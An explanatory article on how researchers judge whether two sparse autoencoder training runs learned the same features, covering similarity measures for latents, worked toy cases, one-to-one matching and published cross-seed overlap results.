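# How to tell whether two interpretability runs found the same features

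## What a run learns and how two runs can differ

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. When a language model reads text, it holds a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word) and updates that list layer by layer. The list at one layer is called an activation vector. An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers then try to describe what each direction stands for, such as a comma, French text, or a word that starts with L. The same method works on image models, where each patch of the image has its own vector.

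Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to turn trained networks back into algorithms people can follow, began using SAEs because single neurons were hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, where the network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. An SAE therefore usually has more directions than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues broke up a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 directions, and in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million directions on GPT-4.

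The directions an SAE learns depend on the run as well as the network. A run is one training of an SAE, with its own data, settings and random seed (the number that determines the starting weights). A second run with a new seed usually learns a different set of directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found a close counterpart for only about 30% of the learned units in one large test. How alarming that is depends on what counts as a counterpart, which can reasonably be defined in several ways.

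If a finding about a feature does not survive retraining, other researchers cannot replicate it, and the labels that people wrote for one run are of no use for the next, as Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. They add that researchers who steer a model or remove a bias from it assume a well-defined target, which an unstable feature is not. A more ambitious hope is that researchers could list every feature in a model and so check, for instance, that it will never lie. Paulo and Belrose set out to test this hope, which depends on there being only one such list.

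### How an SAE works

Take an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers, and an SAE with $m$ learned units, or latents. The encoder gives each latent $j$ a score: the dot product of $x$, minus a fixed offset $b$, with that latent's encoder row $w_j$, plus a bias $\beta_j$. In the basic design a function called ReLU turns negative scores into zero. What remains is the latent's activation $z_j$. The decoder then multiplies each activation by that latent's decoder direction $d_j$ and adds everything up to get the reconstruction $\hat x$:

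$$z_j = \max\bigl(0,\; w_j\cdot(x-b)+\beta_j\bigr), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j .$$

The full set of decoder directions is the run's dictionary, and $m$ is its width. A latent fires, or is active, on an input when $z_j$ is above zero. On most inputs, most latents are inactive. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304 on one layer of the language model GPT-2 small. In all eight, the average token activated between 35 and 44 latents. Some SAEs are less sparse, and in one of the image-model settings studied by Li (2026) in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, an average of 552 out of 6,144 latents were active.

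Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal L = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes activity, because with the first term alone, every latent could be active on every input. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Activations are never negative, so their sum is also their L1 norm, which is why the term is called the "L1 penalty". Ideally the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but training needs a gradient, which the L1 norm provides and a count does not.

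The substitution has two side effects. First, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction at length one, which has since become standard. Second, activations come out too small. Suppose the input is exactly $a$ units along one latent's direction, so that the loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$. The loss is lowest at $z = a-\lambda/2$, which is below the true value $a$ however long training goes on.

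Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with a design called TopK. The encoder computes the scores, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Researchers can then choose the number of active latents directly, and no penalty shrinks the activations that remain.

In a ReLU SAE, whether a latent fires depends only on its own score. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that under TopK it also depends on the scores of the other latents. With $k=2$ and scores of 5, 4 and 3, the third latent does not fire. If it scores 3 again on another input, where the other two score only 1, it fires. So two TopK runs could each contain a latent with exactly the same encoder row and direction, and the two copies could still fire on different inputs because the other latents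 in each run differ.

Some latents never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of a dictionary's latents were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE, which used them. A dead latent still has a decoder direction but no activity to compare, so the percentage of latents that two runs share depends a little on whether the total includes dead ones.

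### Latents and features

Much of this literature uses the word "feature" for two different things. Bricken and colleagues and Li use it for the learned unit. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms, "latent" and "feature", which is clearer. A latent is a component that an SAE learns in a particular run, consisting of an encoder row, an activation and a decoder direction. A feature is a property of the network's representation, which one or more latents may capture. If the programme works, features belong to the network rather than to any one run.

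A latent can be a poor match for the feature it seems to represent. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 SAEs of the language model Gemma-2-2B for latents that represent the first letter of a token. For each letter, they picked the most selective latent that still fired on 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching the letter. The one for "b" also fired on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", so "the letter near the start" would better describe what such latents detect. "Starts with b" is a real feature, but this latent fits it loosely. Two runs could fit the feature loosely in different ways, and their latents would then differ even though both had picked up the same property of the network.

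Latents also vary greatly in how much they matter to the reconstruction. Suvorikova and colleagues measure this with energy, a latent's average squared activation over a set of inputs, $\mathbb E[z_j^2]$. Since decoder directions have length one, energy is also the average squared length of what the latent adds to the reconstruction. A latent that fires rarely or weakly has little energy.

### Why latents have no order

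Latents carry numbers, but the numbers mean nothing. The reconstruction is a sum, and a sum comes out the same in any order. Paulo and Belrose make the point with a shuffled copy: take a trained SAE, put its encoder rows in a random order, and rearrange the biases and decoder columns to match. The copy turns every input into exactly the same output as the original and contains exactly the same latents. Yet anyone who compared the two weight matrices entry by entry would find them wildly different. (The row and the column have to move together. If only the encoder rows move, all the old directions are still there, but they fire on the wrong inputs, and that is a different SAE.)

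The latents in a ReLU SAE can also be rescaled. Multiplying one latent's encoder row and bias by 3 and dividing its decoder direction by 3 leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. Fixing the decoder directions at unit length removes this freedom, but no comparable constraint fixes the order of the latents. Song and colleagues therefore define full agreement between two runs as having the same dictionary up to reordering and rescaling.

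Comparing latent 17 of one run with latent 17 of another is therefore pointless. A method has to either match the latents or use a measure that ignores their order. It should also give a perfect score when it compares a run with a shuffled copy of itself. Li runs this sanity check with a copy that is both reordered and rescaled.

### Three situations

People who ask whether two runs agree may have any of three situations in mind, and the evidence means something different in each.

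Two runs differ least when they use the same network and only the seed changes. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs of 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. The loss has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small adjustment can improve, and different starting points can lead to different ones. The two runs can be compared directly because they have the same width and the same inputs, and their decoder directions lie in the same $n$-dimensional space, so the angle between any two directions is meaningful.

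Two runs can also use the same network but different dictionary widths. Their directions are still comparable, but a complete one-to-one pairing is impossible, for example between 768 latents and 1,536. The extra latents may not represent new features. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits) in a run of width 512 and three in a run of width 4,096, and the three together seemed to cover the same text as the one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares SAEs from one family across seeds at equal width, and also checks which directions persist in wider dictionaries.

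Runs are hardest to compare when they use two separately trained networks. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer (the standard design of language model) with the same architecture and data but a different seed, then trained an SAE on it and compared that with the first network's SAE. Neurons, like latents, have no natural order, so the two networks' activation vectors are in unrelated coordinates, and the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other doesn't show whether the features match. Bricken and colleagues instead compared when latents fire on the same text and which next tokens they make more likely.

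Disagreement is also harder to interpret when the two runs use different networks. Two runs on the same network can differ only because of how the SAEs were trained, but two networks may themselves have learned different things, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge.

### Four small cases

Real dictionaries are too big for anyone to check a comparison method's answer by eye, so the four cases below are small enough to work out by hand. Each has a run A and a run B on the same network and isolates one way they can differ. The numbers are invented, but the patterns come from the literature.

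SPLIT sets one broad latent against two narrow ones. Run A has a "punctuation" latent with decoder direction $u$, which fires equally strongly on every comma and every full stop. Run B has a "comma" latent and a "full stop" latent instead. Each fires at that same strength, but only on its own mark, and the two marks are equally frequent. Their directions tilt 20 degrees to either side of $u$:

$$d_{\text{comma}} = \cos 20^\circ\, u + \sin 20^\circ\, v, \qquad d_{\text{stop}} = \cos 20^\circ\, u - \sin 20^\circ\, v,$$

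where $v$ is a unit vector at right angles to $u$. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, report a natural example from Gemma-2-2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". In the idealized model of splitting that Suvorikova and colleagues use, the narrow latents keep exactly the direction of the broad one. The tilt makes SPLIT a little less tidy than that, since run B's directions record which mark it was and run A's does not.

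COMPOSITION follows an illustration by Leask and colleagues. The network represents coloured shapes: red, green or blue, and circle, square or triangle, with all nine combinations equally frequent. Run A has six latents, one per colour and one per shape, with six mutually orthogonal directions, and two of them fire on any input, each with strength 1. Run B has nine latents, one per combination, and only one fires at a time. Its "blue square" direction lies halfway between run A's "blue" and "square":

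$$d_{\text{blue square}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}).$$

When this latent fires with strength $\sqrt2$, it adds exactly what run A's two latents add in total. The same is true of the other eight, so the two runs give identical reconstructions.

In ABSORPTION, run A has a "starts with L" latent with direction $g$ that fires on every word beginning with L, and a separate "lion" latent with direction $s$, at right angles to $g$. Both fire equally strongly on the word "lion". Run B also has a latent that looks like "starts with L", with the same direction $g$ and the same strength on every other L-word, but it does not fire on "lion". On that word, run B's "lion" latent fires with direction $(g+s)/\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ times the strength of either of run A's two latents, so the reconstructions again agree. The word "lion" accounts for 20% of the energy of run A's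 "starts with L" latent. If that latent fires with equal strength on every L-word, then one L-word in five is "lion", which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple.

The pattern is well documented. Chanin and colleagues describe a latent in an SAE of Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens starting with S and looks like a "starts with S" detector, but does not fire on the token "short". A latent specific to "short" fires there instead. Suvorikova and colleagues turned this pattern into the algebraic model that ABSORPTION follows, though their version allows any fixed ratio between the two strengths on the overlap.

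ROTATION is the odd one out, because no latent in either run is broader or narrower than the others. Run A has four directions $e_1,\dots,e_4$, each of length one and all at right angles. Run B has four directions $f_1,\dots,f_4$ that mix them by the normalized Hadamard matrix, a table of plus and minus signs divided by 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} f_1\\ f_2\\ f_3\\ f_4\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} e_1\\ e_2\\ e_3\\ e_4\end{pmatrix}.$$

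Run B's directions also have length one and are at right angles to each other, and they span the same four-dimensional subspace. Any weighted sum of run A's four directions is therefore also a weighted sum of run B's.

But to recover $e_2$, for example, run B needs $\tfrac12(f_1-f_2+f_3-f_4)$. Two of those coefficients are negative, whereas the activations of a ReLU SAE never are. ROTATION therefore allows signed coefficients, which makes it the least realistic of the four cases. It is still worth including because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a synthetic model in which SAEs can recover the right low-dimensional subspace while the individual latents inside it still vary from seed to seed.

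## Comparing two single features: direction, activity and effect

To compare two dictionaries, researchers first need a score for a single pair of latents, one from each run. Each latent has a direction, a pattern of activity across inputs, and an effect on the network's output through the later layers. Two latents can be similar in one of these respects and very different in another, so Suvorikova and colleagues define separate cosines for direction, activity and effect.

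### Three cosines

Decoder cosine is the simplest. Decoder directions have length one, so the cosine of the angle between latent $j$ of run A and latent $k$ of run B is just their dot product:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j\cdot d_k .$$

It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and computing it takes only the weights of the two SAEs.

Activation cosine also takes a set of inputs. Run both SAEs on the same text and list each latent's activations, one number per token. The activation cosine is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

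$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb E[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[z_j^2]\;\mathbb E[z_k^2]}},$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over the inputs. Activations are never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the two latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are proportional, even if one always fires at half the strength of the other.

Unlike an ordinary correlation, this formula does not subtract the averages, which raises the score of latents that fire often. Suppose two latents fire independently, each on a fraction $p$ of tokens and always with strength 1. They fire together on $p^2$ of the tokens, so their activation cosine is $p^2/p = p$. This is negligible if each fires on one token in a thousand, but 0.5 if each fires on half of all tokens.

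Causal similarity compares the output changes that come from removing each latent. Let $F$ be the rest of the network, which turns the activation vector $x$ into an output such as the logits (the scores a language model gives to each possible next token). Removing latent $j$ means subtracting its contribution $z_j d_j$ from $x$ and letting $F$ run on the result. The change in the output, and the similarity between two such changes, are

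$$e_j(x) = F(x - z_j d_j) - F(x), \qquad s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb E[e_j\cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb E\|e_k\|^2}} .$$

A score of −1 means the two removals push the output in opposite directions. This measure takes the most compute of the three, because the later layers have to run again for every latent tested.

Paulo and Belrose also use the cosine between encoder rows, a stand-in for activity that takes little compute, because a latent's encoder row helps determine when it fires. It often agrees with decoder cosine. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched the latents of a published Gemma SAE to those of a new one, once by encoder and once by decoder. Most latents with high decoder similarity also had high encoder similarity, but a smaller group got different partners from the two matchings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues against using encoder similarity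 to test whether two latents are redundant, because encoder rows work as gates and must be nearly orthogonal to typical activation vectors to keep latents silent most of the time. Activation cosine avoids this dispute because it measures firing directly.

### Direction and activity can come apart

Decoder cosine and activation cosine do not constrain each other, even when reconstruction is perfect. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this by constructing examples of both extremes.

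Two latents can have the same decoder direction but never fire on the same input. Suppose every activation vector is $x = zg$, where $g$ is a fixed unit vector and only the strength $z$ varies. Both latents have direction $g$, but one fires with strength $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, and the other fires with strength $z$ when $z$ is above 2. Their outputs always sum to $zg$. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation cosine is 0.

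For the second, let $x = z(g_1+g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles. One latent has direction $g_1$ and the other $g_2$. Both always fire with strength $z$. The reconstruction is again exact, but now the decoder cosine is 0 and the activation cosine is 1.

Training would not produce either pair exactly. A plain ReLU encoder could not implement the first, because a latent whose score rises with $z$ cannot stop firing once $z$ passes 2. However, SPLIT gives the same scores with an ordinary encoder if the tilt is reduced to zero, so that the comma and full-stop latents both have direction $u$. They still never fire together, as long as their encoder rows can distinguish the marks by some other direction in the activation vector, which other latents reconstruct. The second pair is wasteful, since one latent with direction $(g_1+g_2)/\sqrt2$ could replace both, and training for sparsity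 favours that. Real latents that nearly always fire together probably differ on at least some inputs.

### Measuring SPLIT

With SPLIT's original tilt of 20 degrees, the punctuation latent and the comma latent have a decoder cosine of $\cos 20^\circ = 0.94$, which most people would call a match.

For the activation cosine, let a fraction $p$ of tokens be punctuation, half of it commas, and let every latent fire with strength 1. The two latents fire together on the commas, so $\mathbb E[z_j z_k] = p/2$. The punctuation latent has energy $p$ and the comma latent has energy $p/2$. The activation cosine is therefore

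$$\frac{p/2}{\sqrt{p\cdot p/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71 .$$

The full-stop latent gets the same score. How common punctuation is makes no difference, because $p$ cancels.

Suvorikova and colleagues derive the general rule. If a narrow latent matches a broad one exactly on some inputs and is inactive on the rest, their activation cosine is the square root of the share of the broad latent's energy on the inputs where they match. When a latent splits evenly into $k$ narrower ones, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt k$ with the original, which is 0.58 for three, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten.

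A cutoff of 0.7 is common for decoder cosines; Leask and colleagues used it for their GPT-2 SAEs. Applied to activation cosine, it would narrowly admit an even two-way split and reject an even three-way one. Since $0.7^2 = 0.49$, a narrow latent passes only if it covers at least 49% of the broad latent's energy, so both latents in a two-way split pass only if the division lies between 49:51 and 51:49. If 60% of the marks were commas, the comma latent would score 0.77 and pass, while the full-stop latent would score 0.63 and fail.

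Decoder cosine has the opposite weakness. With no tilt, it is 1 for every narrow latent, whether there are two or a hundred. It can also match the wrong latents. The comma and full-stop directions are 40 degrees apart, which gives a decoder cosine of 0.77. With a cutoff of 0.7, one run's comma latent would therefore count as a match for another run's full-stop latent, even though the two never fire on the same token.

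### How effect depends on direction and activity

Under a simplifying assumption, causal similarity breaks down into the other two. Suppose that the later layers respond to a change in the activation vector by multiplying it by a fixed matrix $J$, the same for every input. Removing latent $j$ then changes the output by $-z_j J d_j$. In the formula for causal similarity, the activations and the directions separate:

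$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb E[z_j z_k]\,(Jd_j\cdot Jd_k)}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[z_j^2]\,\mathbb E[z_k^2]}\;\|Jd_j\|\,\|Jd_k\|} = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k).$$

The second factor is also a decoder cosine, but measured after the later layers have transformed both directions. It cannot exceed 1, so under this assumption causal similarity is never larger than activation cosine. In SPLIT, the causal similarity between the punctuation latent and either of the narrow ones is therefore at most 0.71. If $J$ preserves angles, it is $0.71\times0.94 = 0.66$.

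But $J$ need not preserve angles. If the later layers respond only to the sum of two orthogonal components, two latents with decoder cosine 0 can have exactly the same effect. Latents with nearly the same direction can also have opposite effects. For example, two latents that always fire together could have directions proportional to $u+0.1v$ and $u-0.1v$, which gives a decoder cosine of 0.98. If the later layers discard $u$ and respond only to $v$, removing one latent does the opposite of removing the other, and their causal similarity is −1. This example requires a network that discards everything the two directions have in common, so it shows that such a case is possible, not that it is typical.

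The factorization is exact when $F$ is affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The later layers of a transformer are not affine, so $J$ varies from input to input. If removals are small enough for a linear approximation, activation cosine still gives a similar ceiling, but with more weight on inputs where the two latents strongly affect the output. Larger removals add an error that depends on how strongly the latents fire and how sharply $F$ curves anywhere along the path of the removal, so checking the curvature at the starting point is not enough. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example $F(x) = x + Kx^3$, which has slope 1 and no curvature at zero. A step from 0 to −1 changes the output by $-1-K$, while the linear estimate is −1, an error of $K$.

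If two latents never fire together, their causal similarity is exactly zero, with no approximation needed, because on every input at least one of them is inactive and removing it changes nothing. The comma and full-stop latents therefore have zero causal similarity, even if each makes a capital letter more likely on its own tokens. Causal similarity measures whether two latents have the same effect at the same time, which is a stricter test than whether they have the same effect when each fires.

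### How well decoder cosine predicts the rest

The constructions above prove that the measures can disagree, but not that they often do. In practice, decoder cosine is a fairly good guide to activity. Leask and colleagues compared the GPT-2 SAEs of widths 768 and 1,536 and found that, among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation cosine (R² = 0.87). They chose to use decoder cosine because of this link, because it takes less compute, and because it captures what a latent adds to the reconstruction.

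That figure describes all the pairs together, but someone who wants to carry a label from one run to another cares about a single pair. Even with 87% of the variation accounted for, the typical error in predicting activation cosine is about 36% of its overall spread ($\sqrt{0.13}\approx0.36$). A pair like the ones in SPLIT, with a decoder cosine of 0.94 and an activation cosine of 0.71, could also fall well off the trend for a systematic reason rather than by chance, and a few hundred such pairs among many thousands would hardly change the overall figure.

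The link between direction and activity can also fail across a whole dictionary. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) compared an SAE of 2,048 latents on Pythia-160M with its own random starting point. After one-to-one matching, the average decoder cosine between the untrained and trained latents was 0.895, while the matched activation cosine was only 0.13. A decoder cosine near 0.9 is therefore compatible with almost unrelated activity. The paper gives two explanations for the high decoder cosine. The much more plausible one is that training moves decoder directions very little. The other is that the dictionary is large enough for even random directions to find near-perfect partners, which is wrong because the best of 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.13. Since the comparison is between two stages of one run, it does not show how often two finished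 runs disagree in this way.

How well decoder cosine predicts effect seems to depend on the quality of the SAE. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network whose true features were known, and matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction. Bal then removed that latent and measured how selectively this reduced the feature in the network's output. Among latents that fired, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of this selectivity was 0.86 in a good SAE but only 0.47 in a poor one. Even the good SAE had two matches with cosines above 0.999 in which the latent never fired when the feature was present. This happened because Bal used an unsigned cosine, which counts opposite directions as a perfect match. The toy network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along one axis, and the latent fired for only one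 feature of the pair. The signed decoder cosine defined above would have scored these two matches close to −1.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, found a related limit when tracing how latents at one layer of Pythia-160M influence latents at the next. They found 38,125 combinations of two earlier latents and a later one in which removing one of the earlier latents strongly changed the later one. In 88% of these, neither earlier latent had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. Influence across layers differs from sameness across runs, but both results are reasons not to infer effects from directions alone.

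### Matching explanations

Researchers can also compare latents by their descriptions. Typically, a language model reads passages where a latent fires and writes a short explanation of what the passages have in common. If two latents get the same explanation, they may represent the same feature. Paulo and Belrose give examples from their two runs on Pythia 160M. In a pair with a cosine of 0.75, both explanations are about percent signs. In a pair with a cosine of 0.10, one is about country names in Supreme Court citations and the other is about characters inside longer words. They picked these pairs for their explanation scores, so the examples illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

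Agreement between explanations is the weakest of the four notions. Explanations are often broad enough to fit many different latents. For example, "punctuation" would be a fair description of all three latents in SPLIT. Explanations of the same latent can also vary. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) generated five explanations for one latent of a Pythia-160M SAE, each from a fresh sample of text. All five related to formal or technical writing, but one was "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" and another was "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums". If these two explanations came from different runs, a reader could easily think they described different features.

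Scoring the explanations is not enough to establish whether two features are the same. One common score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from the explanation alone. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports five nearly identical explanations for one latent, all about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but their scores varied across almost the whole possible range.

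### Which measure, on which inputs

Researchers disagree about which measure should identify a latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* favours decoder cosine, because the decoder direction is what the latent writes into the network, while *Feature Lottery?* identifies a latent by the tokens it fires on. The better choice probably depends on the use. Steering a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations requires that direction to recur in the next run, and it hardly matters when the latent would have fired on its own. To reuse labels, researchers need the matching latent to fire on the same tokens as before.

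Activation cosine and causal similarity also depend on the inputs. If SPLIT's two runs process a text with four commas to every full stop, the comma latent scores $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$ against the punctuation latent, and the full-stop latent scores $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$. On a list with commas and no full stops, the comma latent scores 1, although no weight in either SAE has changed. Trained SAEs show a smaller version of this effect. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five runs on a small story-writing model, using a transport plan built on activation cosines, and measured 2.6% higher disagreement on stories about family than on stories about animals. Anyone claiming that two latents are the same therefore has to name the measure and, unless it is decoder cosine, the inputs.

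## One-to-one matching

Scoring the similarity of every pair of latents across two dictionaries produces a table with a row for each latent in run A and a column for each latent in run B. To measure how much the runs agree overall, researchers have to decide which cells to count. Most match each latent with one partner and ignore the other cells.

### The assignment problem

One-to-one matching never gives two latents the same partner, and it makes the total similarity as large as possible. If both runs have $m$ latents, and $S_{jk}$ is the similarity between latent $j$ of run A and latent $k$ of run B, the best matching is

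$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{j,\,\pi(j)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is a permutation, which gives every latent $j$ a partner $\pi(j)$ of its own. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem.

Pairing off the most similar latents first doesn't always give the highest total similarity. Suppose run A has latents A1 and A2, and run B has latents B1 and B2. A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has a similarity of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 first leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.6, so the best matching separates the two most similar latents.

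The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds a best permutation without trying them all, which would take far too long. Its running time grows with the cube of $m$, so a dictionary twice as wide takes about eight times as long. In a blog post on an early stage of Paulo and Belrose's study, their research group EleutherAI reported that matching 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

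When both runs have the same number of latents, the algorithm gives every latent a partner, even if nothing in the other run is similar to it. The matching is therefore evidence of agreement only if the partners are similar, which can be checked by averaging their similarities or by counting the pairs above a cutoff.

Nearest-neighbour matching drops the rule that partners must be different. Each latent of run A takes its most similar latent in run B, and the average of these best similarities is the mean maximum cosine:

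$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\,\max_k\; d_j\cdot d_k .$$

Braun, Taylor and colleagues compared seeds this way on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty learned similar directions across seeds, while SAEs trained to preserve only the network's output, not its activations, learned quite different directions with each seed.

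Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less compute than one-to-one matching, and one latent's result doesn't depend on how the others are matched. That suits researchers who want to know which particular latents recur. Gerasimov and colleagues use it with a decoder cosine cutoff of 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method and cutoff, and counts a latent as stable only if it passes in every other run.

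The drawback is that many latents can have the same partner. Suppose run A has a thousand near-copies of one direction, and run B has that direction once, among 999 others unlike it. The score is almost perfect when matching starts from run A, but close to zero when it starts from run B. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the scores from both sides, so the order of the runs doesn't matter.

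### One score for two dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their *Position* paper, boil the Hungarian matching down to one number. They call it the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two runs of equal width with decoder directions of length one,

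$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B)=\frac1m\,\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl|\,d^A_j\cdot d^B_{\pi(j)}\bigr| .$$

If the widths differ, the general version makes as many pairs as the smaller run has latents and averages over those.

Because the formula takes the absolute value, opposite directions count as a perfect match, as they did in Bal's two false matches. Song and colleagues allow this because they ignore rescaling, including by negative numbers. But in an SAE whose activations cannot be negative, two opposite latents do different things.

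To check PW-MCC, Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with known true directions. When the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were true directions, agreement between runs rose and fell during training along with the runs' agreement with the true directions. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, the runs' agreement with the true directions was 0.95, but their agreement with each other was only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that, with the extra latents, each run has several good candidates for the same true direction, and different runs end up with different ones. Part of the gap may also come from averaging over only 80 latents in the comparison with the true directions but all 160 in the comparison between runs. Either way, a low PW-MCC does not mean that the runs failed to find the true directions.

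### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test. They trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M that differed only in their starting weights. Both used the TopK design, had 32,768 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose then ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the cosines between encoder rows and once on the cosines between decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the latents were shared. In the first version of their paper, they call the others "orphans".

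The cosine similarities of matched latents fall into two clusters, averaging 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agree on a partner and 0.33 where they disagree. EleutherAI's post uses this pattern to explain the 0.7 cutoff, which excludes more than 99% of the latents whose two matchings disagree. The cutoff therefore filters out false matches well, but it may also reject true ones. The post also gives the shared portion as 53%, using the same definition and what appears to be the same setting, so the 42% figure is not very precise.

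Paulo and Belrose's lower figure of 30% comes from SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model. They also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine seeds. About 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8\approx0.013$). Latents must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur, with some appearing in nearly every run and others in almost none. The number without a counterpart fell more slowly with each added seed, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. Some latents may therefore never recur, though nine seeds are few to extrapolate from.

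The overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries became wider and as more latents were active per input, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement between seeds, because absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active latents, while overlap increases with both.

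Latents that fire more often also tend to match better across runs. Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs of two TopK runs by frequency and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, the rarest latents also tended to lack counterparts, but a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than latents that recurred in every run.

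Many orphans are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model each latent's explanation and had it judge which of 200 text sequences activated the latent. Half of the sequences did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and the average was 0.72. Latents that recurred in more runs tended to score higher, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. In a pair chosen for its contrast, an orphan that fires on definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text scored 0.91, while its assigned partner, at a similarity of 0.27, scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run probably misses a number of interpretable features. But several latents in the other run could together cover an orphan's feature, and one-to-one matching cannot distinguish that from a missing feature.

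### How a mean of 0.80 fits with a share of 42%

Song and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. Their TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, and they argue that high consistency is achievable. This seems to contradict the 42%, but both figures could describe the same two runs. If 42% of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other 58% had a cosine of 0.69, the mean would be

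$$0.42\times1+0.58\times0.69\approx0.82 .$$

With a mean of 0.82, as few as 40% of the pairs could reach 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's test can also reject a pair because of its encoder rows, which PW-MCC does not use.

Real cosines are less extreme than in this example. Between two of Song and colleagues' TopK runs, 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. The mean was about 0.82, so more than half of all pairs must exceed 0.7. It is unknown how many would also pass the encoder test.

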